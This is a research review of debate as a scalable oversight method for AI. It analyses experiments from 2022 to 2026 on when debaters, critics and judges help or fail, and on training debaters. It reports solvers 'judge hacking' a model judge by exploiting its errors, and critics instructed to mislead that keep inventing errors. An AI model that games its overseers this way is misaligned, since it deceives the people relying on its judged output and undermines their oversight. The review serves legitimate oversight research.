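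A large benefit would probably have shown up in the results, which were mixed. The five text tasks contained 640 questions, enough to give a study about a 95% chance of detecting a ten-point gain. For comparison, the GPT-4 Turbo judge in the hidden-story experiment had gained 28 points over working alone.

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who had led the study with human debaters, called the lack of positive results on these tasks "a little bit disappointing".

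### What changed between the failures and the successes

| Study | Debaters | Judge | Judge's access to the text | Turns | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Freelance writers | 194 crowdworkers | 90 seconds | 1 | Story and excerpts | No benefit from arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Freelance writers | 16 selected freelancers | 5 minutes | 2 | Story and excerpts | No benefit from arguments |
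| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly competitive debaters | People from the same group | Hidden | Judge decides (average 2.7) | Consultancy | 84% v. 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People from the same group | Hidden | Judge decides (average 3.8) | Consultancy | 78% v. 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 arguments | GPT-4 Turbo | Hidden | 3 | Consultancy | 76% v. 54% |
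| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 arguments | 21 people | Hidden | 3 | Consultancy | 88% v. 78% |
| Kenton and colleagues, three tasks | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Four models | Hidden | 3 | Judge alone | Better for three of four judges |
| Kenton and colleagues, five tasks | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Four models | Visible | 3 | Judge alone | Better for one judge, unclear for one, worse for two |

Every column of the table changed between the two-turn failure and the 2023 success. At least one of these changes, or some combination of them, mattered, but the success does not show which. The comparison therefore does not establish why the 2022 experiments failed.

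Later experiments help narrow the list because they varied some of these factors separately. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and their debates succeeded despite having a fixed length. This counts against two of the three differences that Michael and colleagues listed, and leaves the third, hiding the story from the judges. The evidence is not conclusive, because interaction or open-ended length might matter more when the debaters are human.

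The change of baseline may matter as much as anything the debaters did. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has excerpts from both sides. Khan and colleagues ran nearly the same comparison as a side experiment, with GPT-4 Turbo judging debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, because arguments gave the debater with the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead.

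When the two teams made similar comparisons, they got similar results. By the 2022 standard, this part of the 2024 experiment also failed. If Parrish and colleagues had counted the excerpts as part of the debate and compared the two together against the story alone, their first study would have shown a small gain. Some of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from their different baselines.

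### Were the debaters too weak?

If weak debaters caused the failures, debate should help the judge with better debaters and no other changes. It should help even when the judge can see the text, because a skilled debater can point out errors the judge would have missed.

There is good evidence that debater skill matters when the story is hidden from the judge. In the tournament, the judge and the rules stayed the same while the debaters varied, and the judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill. Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, with human judges. Those judges were less accurate than the judges in any experiment with GPT-4 debaters, although the questions were different.

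GPT-4 may not have been too weak to debate in 2023. Debate beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first pilot with human judges, which used the same long-context version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues and did not select for persuasive arguments. Across the pilots, judges who only read the debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time. Michael and colleagues had suspected that their prompts were partly responsible for their study's failure, and Khan and colleagues' result supports this, though the two teams also used different judges and rules. Debaters can therefore be weak because of the model's abilities or its instructions, and researchers can fix poor instructions without waiting for a better model.

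The evidence for this diagnosis is much weaker when the judge can see the text. Kenton and colleagues had five debaters of different strengths write opening arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged them. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate when the article was hidden from it. When the judge could read the article, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised a debater's rating but did not significantly raise accuracy. These experiments covered a narrow range of skill, so they do not rule out a benefit from much better debaters.

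Judges' mistakes also differed between the two kinds of task. In the hidden-story debates that human judges got wrong, Khan and colleagues blamed poor use of evidence by the honest debater in 67% of cases, and Michael and colleagues in 46%. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 mistakes by their strongest judge on two tasks with visible text, and found poor arguments from the honest debater in only three. On the logic task, the judge made a logical error in 11 of 12 cases, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. A better debater would have been little help when the judge ignored correct objections.

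Kenton and colleagues found that debaters were usually more persuasive when they defended the right answer, especially on tasks with visible text. This fits the claim that the truth is easier to defend, but it does not show that the debate helped. A judge who can work out the answer alone will tend to side with the honest debater, whatever the two debaters say.

### Does debate mainly pass on hidden evidence?

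The rival diagnosis is that debate works in these experiments because it gives the judge evidence from a text the judge cannot read. If this is right, debate should help a lot when the text is hidden and little or not at all when it is visible. Most of the benefit should come from quotations, and stronger debaters should help mainly by choosing better ones.

Most of the results fit this explanation. Excerpts helped the 2022 judges, but arguments did not. In 2024, quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments. In the tournament, the stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Debate's benefit was smaller and less consistent in the tasks where Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judges.

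This diagnosis explains the 2022 failures better than the debaters' weakness does. The judges could skim the story, and even in the baseline they saw the excerpts that both writers had chosen, so the arguments could add little new evidence.

In 2023, judges were more accurate with human debaters than with human consultants, even though the debaters revealed less of the story on average (3.5% versus 5.8%). The amount of evidence is therefore not the whole explanation, and it probably mattered which passages the debaters and consultants revealed. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the second debater has a reason to reveal what the first leaves out.

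Competition over evidence was part of the original proposal for debate. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the two programs only revealed hidden pixels and made no arguments. So if debate helps a judge who can't see all the evidence, that is a success for one version of the idea. But the theory also predicts that debate helps when nothing is hidden, as in the example of counting primes, and success with a hidden story is little evidence for that prediction.

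Researchers disagree about how realistic it is to hide the story from the judge. Michael and colleagues argue that it resembles supervising a system that knows far more than its judge. Kenton and colleagues reply that future systems will probably also be better at reasoning, and that people may have no equivalent of the tool that verifies quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on such a tool, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story. In 2023, Bowman pointed out that if a debate about a story continues long enough, the debaters end up quoting all of it, and the judge can ignore the arguments and read the quotations.

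Visible-text tasks also leave less room for improvement than hidden-story tasks. A judge who cannot see the story starts near 50% accuracy, whereas the judge models in the early benchmark experiments by Khan and colleagues were already right more than 70% of the time. The team therefore tried GPQA, a set of science questions so difficult that GPT-4 scored below 40%. Debate did not help there either, but this time the questions were hard for the debaters as well as the judge, and the debaters seemed to know too little to make a good case.

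A clean test would use the same questions, debaters and judges twice, and change only whether the judge could read the text. Kenton and colleagues came close by including GPQA in two forms. In one, everyone saw only the question, and in the other, the debaters also saw an expert's explanation of the answer, which was hidden from the judge. But the explanation made the debaters better informed as well as giving them something to reveal, so comparing the two forms would not show whether the debaters or the task caused the earlier failures.

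### What happened to the excuses from 2022

Experiments have not supported the suggestion that debate needs more turns. Adding counter-arguments did not help in 2022. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds with AI judges and found no gain from extra rounds, and the accuracy of the weaker GPT-3.5 judge fell after the second round. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and two, even with debaters trained to win.

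Most of these tests used AI judges, and people may use extra turns better. Of the 2023 human debates that judges got wrong, a quarter were decided after a single round. In Khan and colleagues' survey, 44% of the human judges said that more than three rounds would be useful. Too few rounds could therefore still help explain the failures with human judges, though nobody has shown that extra rounds would make them more accurate.

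Lack of time is a weaker explanation. The arguments did not help with a limit of five minutes any more than they had with 90 seconds, though the team also changed the judges and added counter-arguments. Distrust of the arguments is harder to assess. In the first study, judges who reported ignoring the arguments were no more or less accurate than those who used them, which suggests that persuading everyone to read them would not have changed much.

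In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues also noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers. Later teams used stricter filters. Khan and colleagues, for example, kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Their experiment succeeded, but they had changed too many other things to attribute the success to the filter. Ambiguity did, however, account for six of the 12 mistakes that Kenton and colleagues examined on TruthfulQA.

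The last excuse was that reading comprehension was the wrong kind of task, and that debate might help on "highly technical tasks". Unlike the other excuses, this one predicted success in a new area. The 2024 experiments gave it little support. Debate helped one of the two judges that Kenton and colleagues considered most relevant, and earlier attempts with GPT-4 had mostly failed.

By 2026 the prediction looked better. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, where the judge did not need a hidden text, if the judge was capable enough. The successful pairings of debaters and judges used models from three families: Claude Opus, Gemini and Qwen. Models trained through debate have since improved at mathematics too. Debate can therefore do more than pass on hidden evidence, although passing on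 hidden evidence remains the best explanation for the pattern of results up to 2024.

The newer results do not show that weak debaters caused the earlier failures on visible text. The 2026 experiments used far stronger debaters than Gemini Pro 1.5, but also far stronger judges, different questions and a different baseline. Elasky and colleagues found the benefit only when the judge was above a certain level of capability, so weak judges are now as plausible an explanation for the earlier failures as weak debaters.

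## Is the judge to blame when debate does not help?

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published mostly negative results on debate and concluded that the judge was the weak point. In May, they and Goyal reported mostly positive results and replaced that general claim with two conditions that other teams can measure.

### One failure, two explanations

The February study paired GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3-8B debaters with a Qwen3-4B judge, on programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. In half the comparisons both debaters wrote a solution, and the judge could accept or reject each one. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, matched it in four and beat it in one. In nearly every condition, judges did at least as well when they saw only the solutions, without arguments.

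The worst results came when both debaters were wrong. In one set of programming debates, the judge gave the right verdict in 11% of these cases, compared with 62% under consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako thought that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections assumes that one of them must be right. If so, more arguments only give a credulous judge more chances to go wrong.

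In the May paper, Elasky and colleagues blame the benchmark for the same failure. One task asked for a series of dates that included both ends of a range. For 1 to 10 January, that means ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote reasonable programs, which the judge accepted but the test rejected. The team had repaired some tasks before the February experiment, but a later automated review flagged problems in 646 of the original 1,140.

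The same tests scored both debate and consultancy, so faulty tests alone cannot explain why debate did worse. They could explain it if debate also made judges more likely to accept correct programs that the tests wrongly failed. Judges would then have done better with debate but received lower scores. The May study does not settle this, because it used new models and tasks.

### What a judge needs from a critic

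In the May experiments, one model writes a solution and defends it. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and gives its reasons. The judge then labels the solution right or wrong. The baseline, open consultancy, has no critic. The tasks are 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid.

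Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in points (hundredths of macro-F1) and how often the judge did some checking of its own. Each range covers the versions with and without the later speeches.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
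|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Sample size is a poor explanation for the two null results, because the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about three points with gpt-oss and five with the smaller Qwen pair.

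Elasky and colleagues instead point to the critic's lead over the judge, which is how much better the critic tells right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the lead was 0.7 points in one and slightly negative in the other. In the other three it was at least 12 points, judging from the scores they report. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that more familiar idea does not explain why debate helped in only some pairings.

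They also think the judge has to check what the critic says. To measure this, they had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and record whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. Each rate in the table comes from 51 to 89 transcripts, so it could be off by 10 to 13 points, but the fall for gpt-oss is far larger.

In one gpt-oss transcript, the judge failed to use a good objection. A program printed 4 when the input was zero, but the correct output was 1, and the critic pointed to this input. The judge drew up a table that wrongly showed the program as having a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. By contrast, in a successful debate between the larger Qwen models, the critic objected that a program used too low a minimum. The judge worked out the correct minimum and tried an input that neither debater had tested.

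Telling judges to be more sceptical may not help. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to build its own test cases. In one debate, the larger Qwen pair's judge responded by inventing a bug in a correct program that both debaters had endorsed. With simpler instructions, this judge did better in consultancy, and debate's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. But the gpt-oss judge scored lower in every format with the simpler instructions.

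Three pairings had both a critic that was better than the judge and a judge that checked, and two had neither, so these results cannot show whether debate needs both. The gpt-oss judge checked far less when it had a critic, yet its score barely changed. If a critic is no better than the judge, debate helps little, however carefully the judge checks.

### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues also had a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, redo the larger Qwen pair's programming verdicts, with the solutions and speeches unchanged. This is the closest they came to isolating the judge's effect. The table compares a judge that saw only the solution with one that also saw the critic's opening statement.

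| Judge and instructions | Solution only | With critic's opening | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.846 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.847 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 | 5.7 |

With the critic's help, the judge scores about 0.85 in every row, regardless of how well it scores alone. Debate helps the weaker judge more only because that judge starts lower. The advantage of full debate over consultancy also shrinks as the judge gets stronger, from 14.0 points to 3.3 with the original instructions.

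A judge who copied the critic would produce this pattern. The judge's score would match the critic's, and on the three successful pairings the two scores were within three points of each other. Debate would then help whenever the critic was better than the judge, and the judge's checking would make no difference.

The high rates of checking count against this explanation, but not decisively, because a judge can work through an example and still adopt the critic's conclusion. In June, Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view despite instructions to verify the solution. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This drop was bigger than for either of the judges that had gained nothing on code. Part of the drop must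 come from the questions, because those a critic gets wrong are usually harder for the judge too.

Recchia and colleagues also raised deference as a rival explanation for how Bowman's participants performed. Copying a better-informed critic raises the judge's score but doesn't protect the judge from a critic that is mistaken or dishonest. A team could test for deference by planting false objections to correct solutions and counting how many the judge rejects.

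Researchers have previously tested whether a judge's credulity explained a debate result. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a model judge that believed the AI arguing to it about 90% of the time. A later study replaced it with a calibrated judge, trained so that its confidence matched how often it was right. As before, debate was the only protocol in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy, so the earlier judge's credulity had not caused that result.

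### Did the June update test the diagnosis?

A diagnosis based on five pairings should be tested on new cases. In June, Elasky and colleagues added three in competition mathematics, using pairs of models they had already used for programming. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

| Debater and judge | Consultancy | Solution only | Full debate | Critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.535 | 0.641 | 0.690 | 0.709 |
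| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.625 |

They count the first two pairs as successes because debate beat consultancy. But consultancy was a weak baseline here, since the consultant's explanations often persuaded judges to accept wrong solutions. Debate improved on a judge who saw only the solution for the larger Qwen pair, but not for gpt-oss.

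The gpt-oss result fits the diagnosis poorly. If the critic had been clearly better than the judge and the judge had checked its claims, the critic's opening should have raised the judge's score, but the score fell slightly. Debate therefore seems to have beaten consultancy without a useful critic, perhaps because an opposing voice undid some of the harm from one-sided explanations. Readers cannot test this directly because, for mathematics, the June post reports neither the critic's lead over the judge nor how often the judge checked claims.

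The post instead says that debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold, which varies by subject. Elasky and colleagues had added this claim to an earlier version after readers said their summary undersold the results. It is a weaker prediction than the two conditions in the May paper, because a threshold that varies is hard to find without running the debates. The judge's own ability to solve the problems does not show whether it is above the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash benefited from debate on logic puzzles although it could solve only 12.5% of them, while gpt-oss-20B did not benefit on programming problems although it could solve 59%.

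In the earlier version of the post, the team had called mathematics graded by its final answer a poor test, because models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. The team could therefore have blamed a null result on the task. Noise of this kind should make a benefit harder to detect, so the gain for the larger Qwen pair still counts as evidence. But the mathematics experiment was a weaker test of the diagnosis than one using a task the team had endorsed beforehand.

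In Lakatos's terms, the May diagnosis is theoretically progressive, because it implies that debate will fail with certain pairings. So far there is little evidence that it is empirically progressive. The larger Qwen pair succeeded again and the smaller one failed again, which adds little new evidence. One pair's result did reverse, but for reasons the diagnosis does not obviously cover.

### Is a critic that may agree still a debater?

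A commenter on the forum post questioned whether Elasky and colleagues had tested debate at all. The critic may agree with the solution, so the commenter thought the protocol sounded like a "scaffolded grader" (a judge with some extra help). The commenter argued that scalable oversight research needs to test the adversarial version.

The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favoured debate. If half the solutions are right, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept solutions, so it could score lower than debate even if its judges were no worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect accounted for only about one point of debate's 14-point gain on the larger Qwen pair's programming tasks. They also reported gains in plain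 accuracy, which were smaller than those in macro-F1 but still ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 points on the five pairings they count as successes.

They conceded that their protocol was not adversarial. They used it partly for fairness, because open consultants choose what to defend and the critic should have the same freedom. In February, Elasky and Nakasako had also argued against training models to defend wrong positions. The team plans to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial games. In the non-adversarial game, debaters who disagree would be rewarded or penalized depending on who was right, and debaters who agree would earn nothing, or a penalty if both were wrong.

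The commenter's point affects what the successes show. In Irving and colleagues' contest, each side gains by exposing the other's lies, but in the May experiments nobody had a reason to lie. When critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions and seldom invented objections to right ones. The results also did not depend on rebuttals. They are therefore good evidence that an independent check by a stronger model helps some judges, but a contest between dishonest debaters might still only confuse those judges.

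The critic contributed more than extra computing time. When the team replaced it with a second consultant that wrote and defended a separate solution, the larger Qwen pair's judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller pair's judge got worse. The benefit came from scrutiny of the solution, which adversarial debate is also meant to provide.

The same gap between the protocols also limits what the failures show. If success with a cooperative critic is weak evidence about adversarial debate, then so are the null results with gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair. A defender who cites the three successes in support of the original idea must also count the two failures against it.

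### People and models as judges

Most of these experiments use a model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe their judges as "stand-ins for human judges". When the aim is human oversight, the assumption that models can stand in for humans is a further auxiliary hypothesis. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested human and model judges on the same material in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026).

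The study used pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies. One pair concerned whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded some exploratory research. The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the simplest condition, people chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant.

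This is encouraging evidence for human judges, especially since Recchia and colleagues had seen people grow more confident in a model's wrong answers. It is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group 80, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a standard error of nearly eight points. The debate group also began about ten points below the others, perhaps by chance, so some of its rise may be regression to the mean. In the three groups who read a debate about the question they had to answer, combined accuracy rose by roughly ten points, from 48% to 59%.

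Carro and colleagues also combined individual verdicts into group votes. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after debate, the best result for people. If voting helps without any change to the debate, some of the remaining errors are due to individual judges. Letting people discuss the debate first did not improve their accuracy, and larger panels of model judges did no better than small ones.

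The model judges gave mixed results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The title's contrast between humans and models needs care because the two groups had very different starting points. The models had probably seen many of these facts in training, so debate had little to add. Even Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell, ended about 20 points above the people debate had helped. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about each technology. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by seven and ten points, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The models were also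 told to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons, so a failure to change may show only that a model gave more weight to the instruction to hold the belief.

Earlier studies do not support a simple rule that debate helps people and not models. In the hidden-story experiments by Khan and colleagues, debate helped both human and model judges a great deal. Rahman and colleagues (2025) also divided human and model judges by their prior beliefs, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues report that debate outperformed consultancy there, and that models given personas judged better than people did. Parrish and colleagues' null results came from human judges.

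Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief the judge already holds. This would explain why debate helped Khan's model judges so much and Carro's so little. It also implies that models are reasonable stand-ins for human judges when both lack the same information, but poor ones when the model could answer correctly without the debate.

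A null result with a model judge is therefore weaker evidence against human oversight than it first appears, particularly if the judge scored well unaided. Successes with model judges, including the three from May, are likewise weaker evidence for human oversight. Both kinds of result count fully when developers plan to use model judges in training, because a model judge that does not benefit from debate is then a failure of the method they intend to use.

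### Too weak and too strong

Researchers now blame some judges for being too weak and others for being too capable relative to the debaters. Elasky and colleagues say that weak judges fail to check a critic's claims, and Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was too weak to follow their debates. But debate's benefit also shrank when Elasky's team gave the larger Qwen pair a stronger judge, and Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters.

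The July 2026 study *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* provides some of the clearest evidence about weak judges. It used 620 questions on which two expert models disagreed and one was right. The judges answered only about 20% correctly on their own, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading independent advice from both experts, and 62.1% after the experts had worked through their disagreement together. Picking one of the experts' answers at random would give 50%, so debate gave these judges two candidate answers but no evident ability to choose between them.

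When the experts work through their disagreement, a weak judge has little left to decide. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and a GPT-4o-mini judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Always trusting the better expert of each pair would have scored higher still, at 64.6%, but a judge would have to know which expert was better. The method also depends on the experts being honest, because this judge would almost certainly accept a falsehood they agreed on.

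With the strongest judges in that study, debate did slightly better than the collaborative method, so greater judge capability helped debate there, whereas in the Qwen experiment it reduced debate's advantage. The two findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. A stronger judge can choose better between rival arguments, but it also needs less help.

Carro and colleagues combine the two explanations by tentatively proposing that debate works best within an intermediate range of capability gaps. As it stands, the proposal can be used to explain away almost any null result, since a critic can call the judge too weak if it scored badly and too strong if it scored well. It also fits their own data poorly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly the same accuracy before the debate, yet debate helped one and appeared to harm the other. The human judges, whose capability gap was presumably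 the largest, also gained from debate.

The proposal would become a prediction if it defined the limits of the range using something a team can measure before the main experiment. The critic's lead is the best candidate so far. In the May data, debate did not help when the lead was below one point and helped a lot when it was 12 or more. In the rerun with the stronger Qwen judge, the lead was roughly two to six points and the gain from the critic's opening was about five. The benefit seems to grow gradually with the lead rather than appear at a threshold. This measure cannot yet be applied to Carro's results because that study does not report how accurate the debaters were.

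The critic's lead over the judge explains why a judge can be too strong, but the claim that a judge can be too weak depends on how much the judge checks. A team could test that claim by pairing a judge that rarely checks with a far better critic, a combination missing from the five original pairings. If debate failed, the lack of checking would be a good explanation. If it succeeded, the judge would probably be copying the critic, so its higher score would be little evidence that a weak judge can supervise a stronger model.

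## Does debate have to be trained before it can be tested?

Most of the null results so far come from inference-only experiments, in which researchers prompt existing models to debate without training them on the outcome. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, so a defender of debate can argue that these experiments did not test the proposal. Several teams have since trained debaters, and their results support part of this defence.

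### An excuse older than the failures

Nobody invented this defence to explain away a failure. The 2018 proposal came four years before the first null results with human writers.

Kenton and colleagues included the same caveat with their mixed results in 2024, and added that earlier training for honesty might have handicapped whichever debater had to defend the wrong answer. They hoped that further training would improve both the judge's accuracy and the debaters' skill, and suggested that extra rounds might begin to help once models had learned to use them for rebuttals.

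A caveat like this easily turns into an explanation. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs*, researchers in an earlier study, whose results match those of 2024, attributed debate's small benefit partly to the lack of training. Kenton and colleagues had made the more modest claim that the lack of training was a reason to stay optimistic. An untested method may still work, but it may also do worse.

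Training might succeed where prompting fails because inference-only studies usually measure how often the judge is right, whereas developers who train a model with debate want the model's own answers to be right. In a blog post about their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues explain that after training they keep only the problem-solving model's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

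An unreliable judge can still be useful for this purpose. Suppose it approves 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, its verdicts are correct only 55% of the time, but right answers still earn more reward on average, so training favours them. Training can also make things worse. The judge may approve one kind of wrong answer 90% of the time. Such answers might be too rare to affect an inference-only test, but training would make them common because they earn the most reward.

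Researchers have sometimes treated inference-only results as evidence about training. In 2023, a team at the AI company Anthropic required success with prompted models before it would start reinforcement learning. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues picked the most persuasive of four arguments as a stand-in for training, and called the lack of benefit "a mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on scalable oversight, went further and described positive results from this kind of selection as necessary, though not sufficient, for reinforcement learning to work with the same protocol and kind of task.

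If that condition is correct, a sound null result from selecting the best arguments also counts against the training claim. A defender can reject the condition, but must explain why inference-only successes are evidence about training if inference-only failures are not. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem by claiming less. They found that rebuttals did not change judges' verdicts on prompted debates, and they conclude only that this leaves open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

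### Two early attempts

Anthropic's 2023 update describes one of the first attempts to train debaters. Two copies of Claude 2, neither seeing the other's arguments, argued about a story that the judge could not read. Reinforcement learning rewarded each copy for how strongly the judge favoured its answer, while the judge was trained separately to predict the correct answers. The debaters became more persuasive. After 50 training steps, the judge was right 77.7% of the time, up from 73.1%, while a judge trained without the debates stayed at about 67%.

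The judge was learning too, so this gain does not show that better debaters helped it. When the team compared debaters of different strengths, it found no strong link between their skill and the judge's accuracy. The team thought the limited capabilities of current models were a more likely explanation for this than a flaw in debate.

A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found such a link with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that was probably no more capable than Claude 2. Debaters again argued about stories the judge couldn't see, but this time the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which stayed fixed while they trained. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 0.000001), although training did not reward the debaters for making the judge accurate. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement. This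 makes weak debaters a less likely explanation for Anthropic's result, though the 2024 study also used a different judge and training method.

Much of the four-point gain may have come from added evidence, since training nearly doubled the number of words that debaters quoted from the story. A judge who read two consultants' separate arguments side by side was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate, so the debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little.

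Both projects assigned each debater an answer to defend, so they could test whether training made debates more informative, but not whether it made a model's own answers more accurate.

### Training on mathematics problems

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and measured the accuracy of its own answers. The training problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. As the solver, the model writes a solution, and as the critic, it argues that the solution is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that can solve about 67% of the problems itself, judges each exchange eight times and stays the same throughout. Each role's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour. In the baseline, there is no critic and the judge sees only the solution.

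On new problems, debate's peak accuracy was about two points above the baseline's. That closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the true answers, which serves as a rough ceiling.

Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important. The baseline solver began judge hacking, or winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less accurate. With debate, the verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Developers who lack the true answers would value this stability, because they cannot tell when a model has peaked and stop there.

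Kenton and colleagues scored the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A judge who approves almost everything scores close to 0, even when most of the solutions are right.

These results support the defence, because most of debate's advantage appeared during training. A test of the starting models alone would probably have missed it. The results gave less support to Kenton and colleagues' earlier suggestion about extra rounds. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped with a weakened judge but not with the standard one.

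Training also overrode some of the prompts, which is another reason to be cautious about inference-only failures. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others never to suggest that a solution was correct, but after training both groups were equally adversarial. A solver told to give wrong answers still reached a similar peak accuracy with training. A badly worded prompt that ruins an inference-only study may therefore do little harm once the models are trained. Training did not override every prompt, however, and critics told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors.

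The two-point gain is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The ceiling also comes from a single run. Debate closed 45% of the gap as measured, but it would have closed 37% if the ceiling's true value were one point higher, or 57% if it were one point lower.

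Slower training might explain part of the stability. To keep the two roles balanced, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, which made each adjustment to the model smaller. Also, only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver may therefore have taken longer to learn how to fool the judge. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't isolate the effect of slower training. But the debate-trained model stopped improving about 40% of the way through and then kept its accuracy for many more steps, which slow learning alone does not easily explain. A baseline run at the lower learning rate would be a better test.

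### Is the word limit an ad hoc repair?

The success on mathematics depended on the word limit for critics. In preliminary runs without it, the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. A sceptic could say that debate failed and the team then added rules until it worked.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words led to similar peak accuracy. This weakens the sceptic's charge, which would be strongest if success had depended on finding exactly the right number of words. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, as one would expect if length was the problem, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable. Restrictions also do not help automatically. When the team made the baseline solver write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

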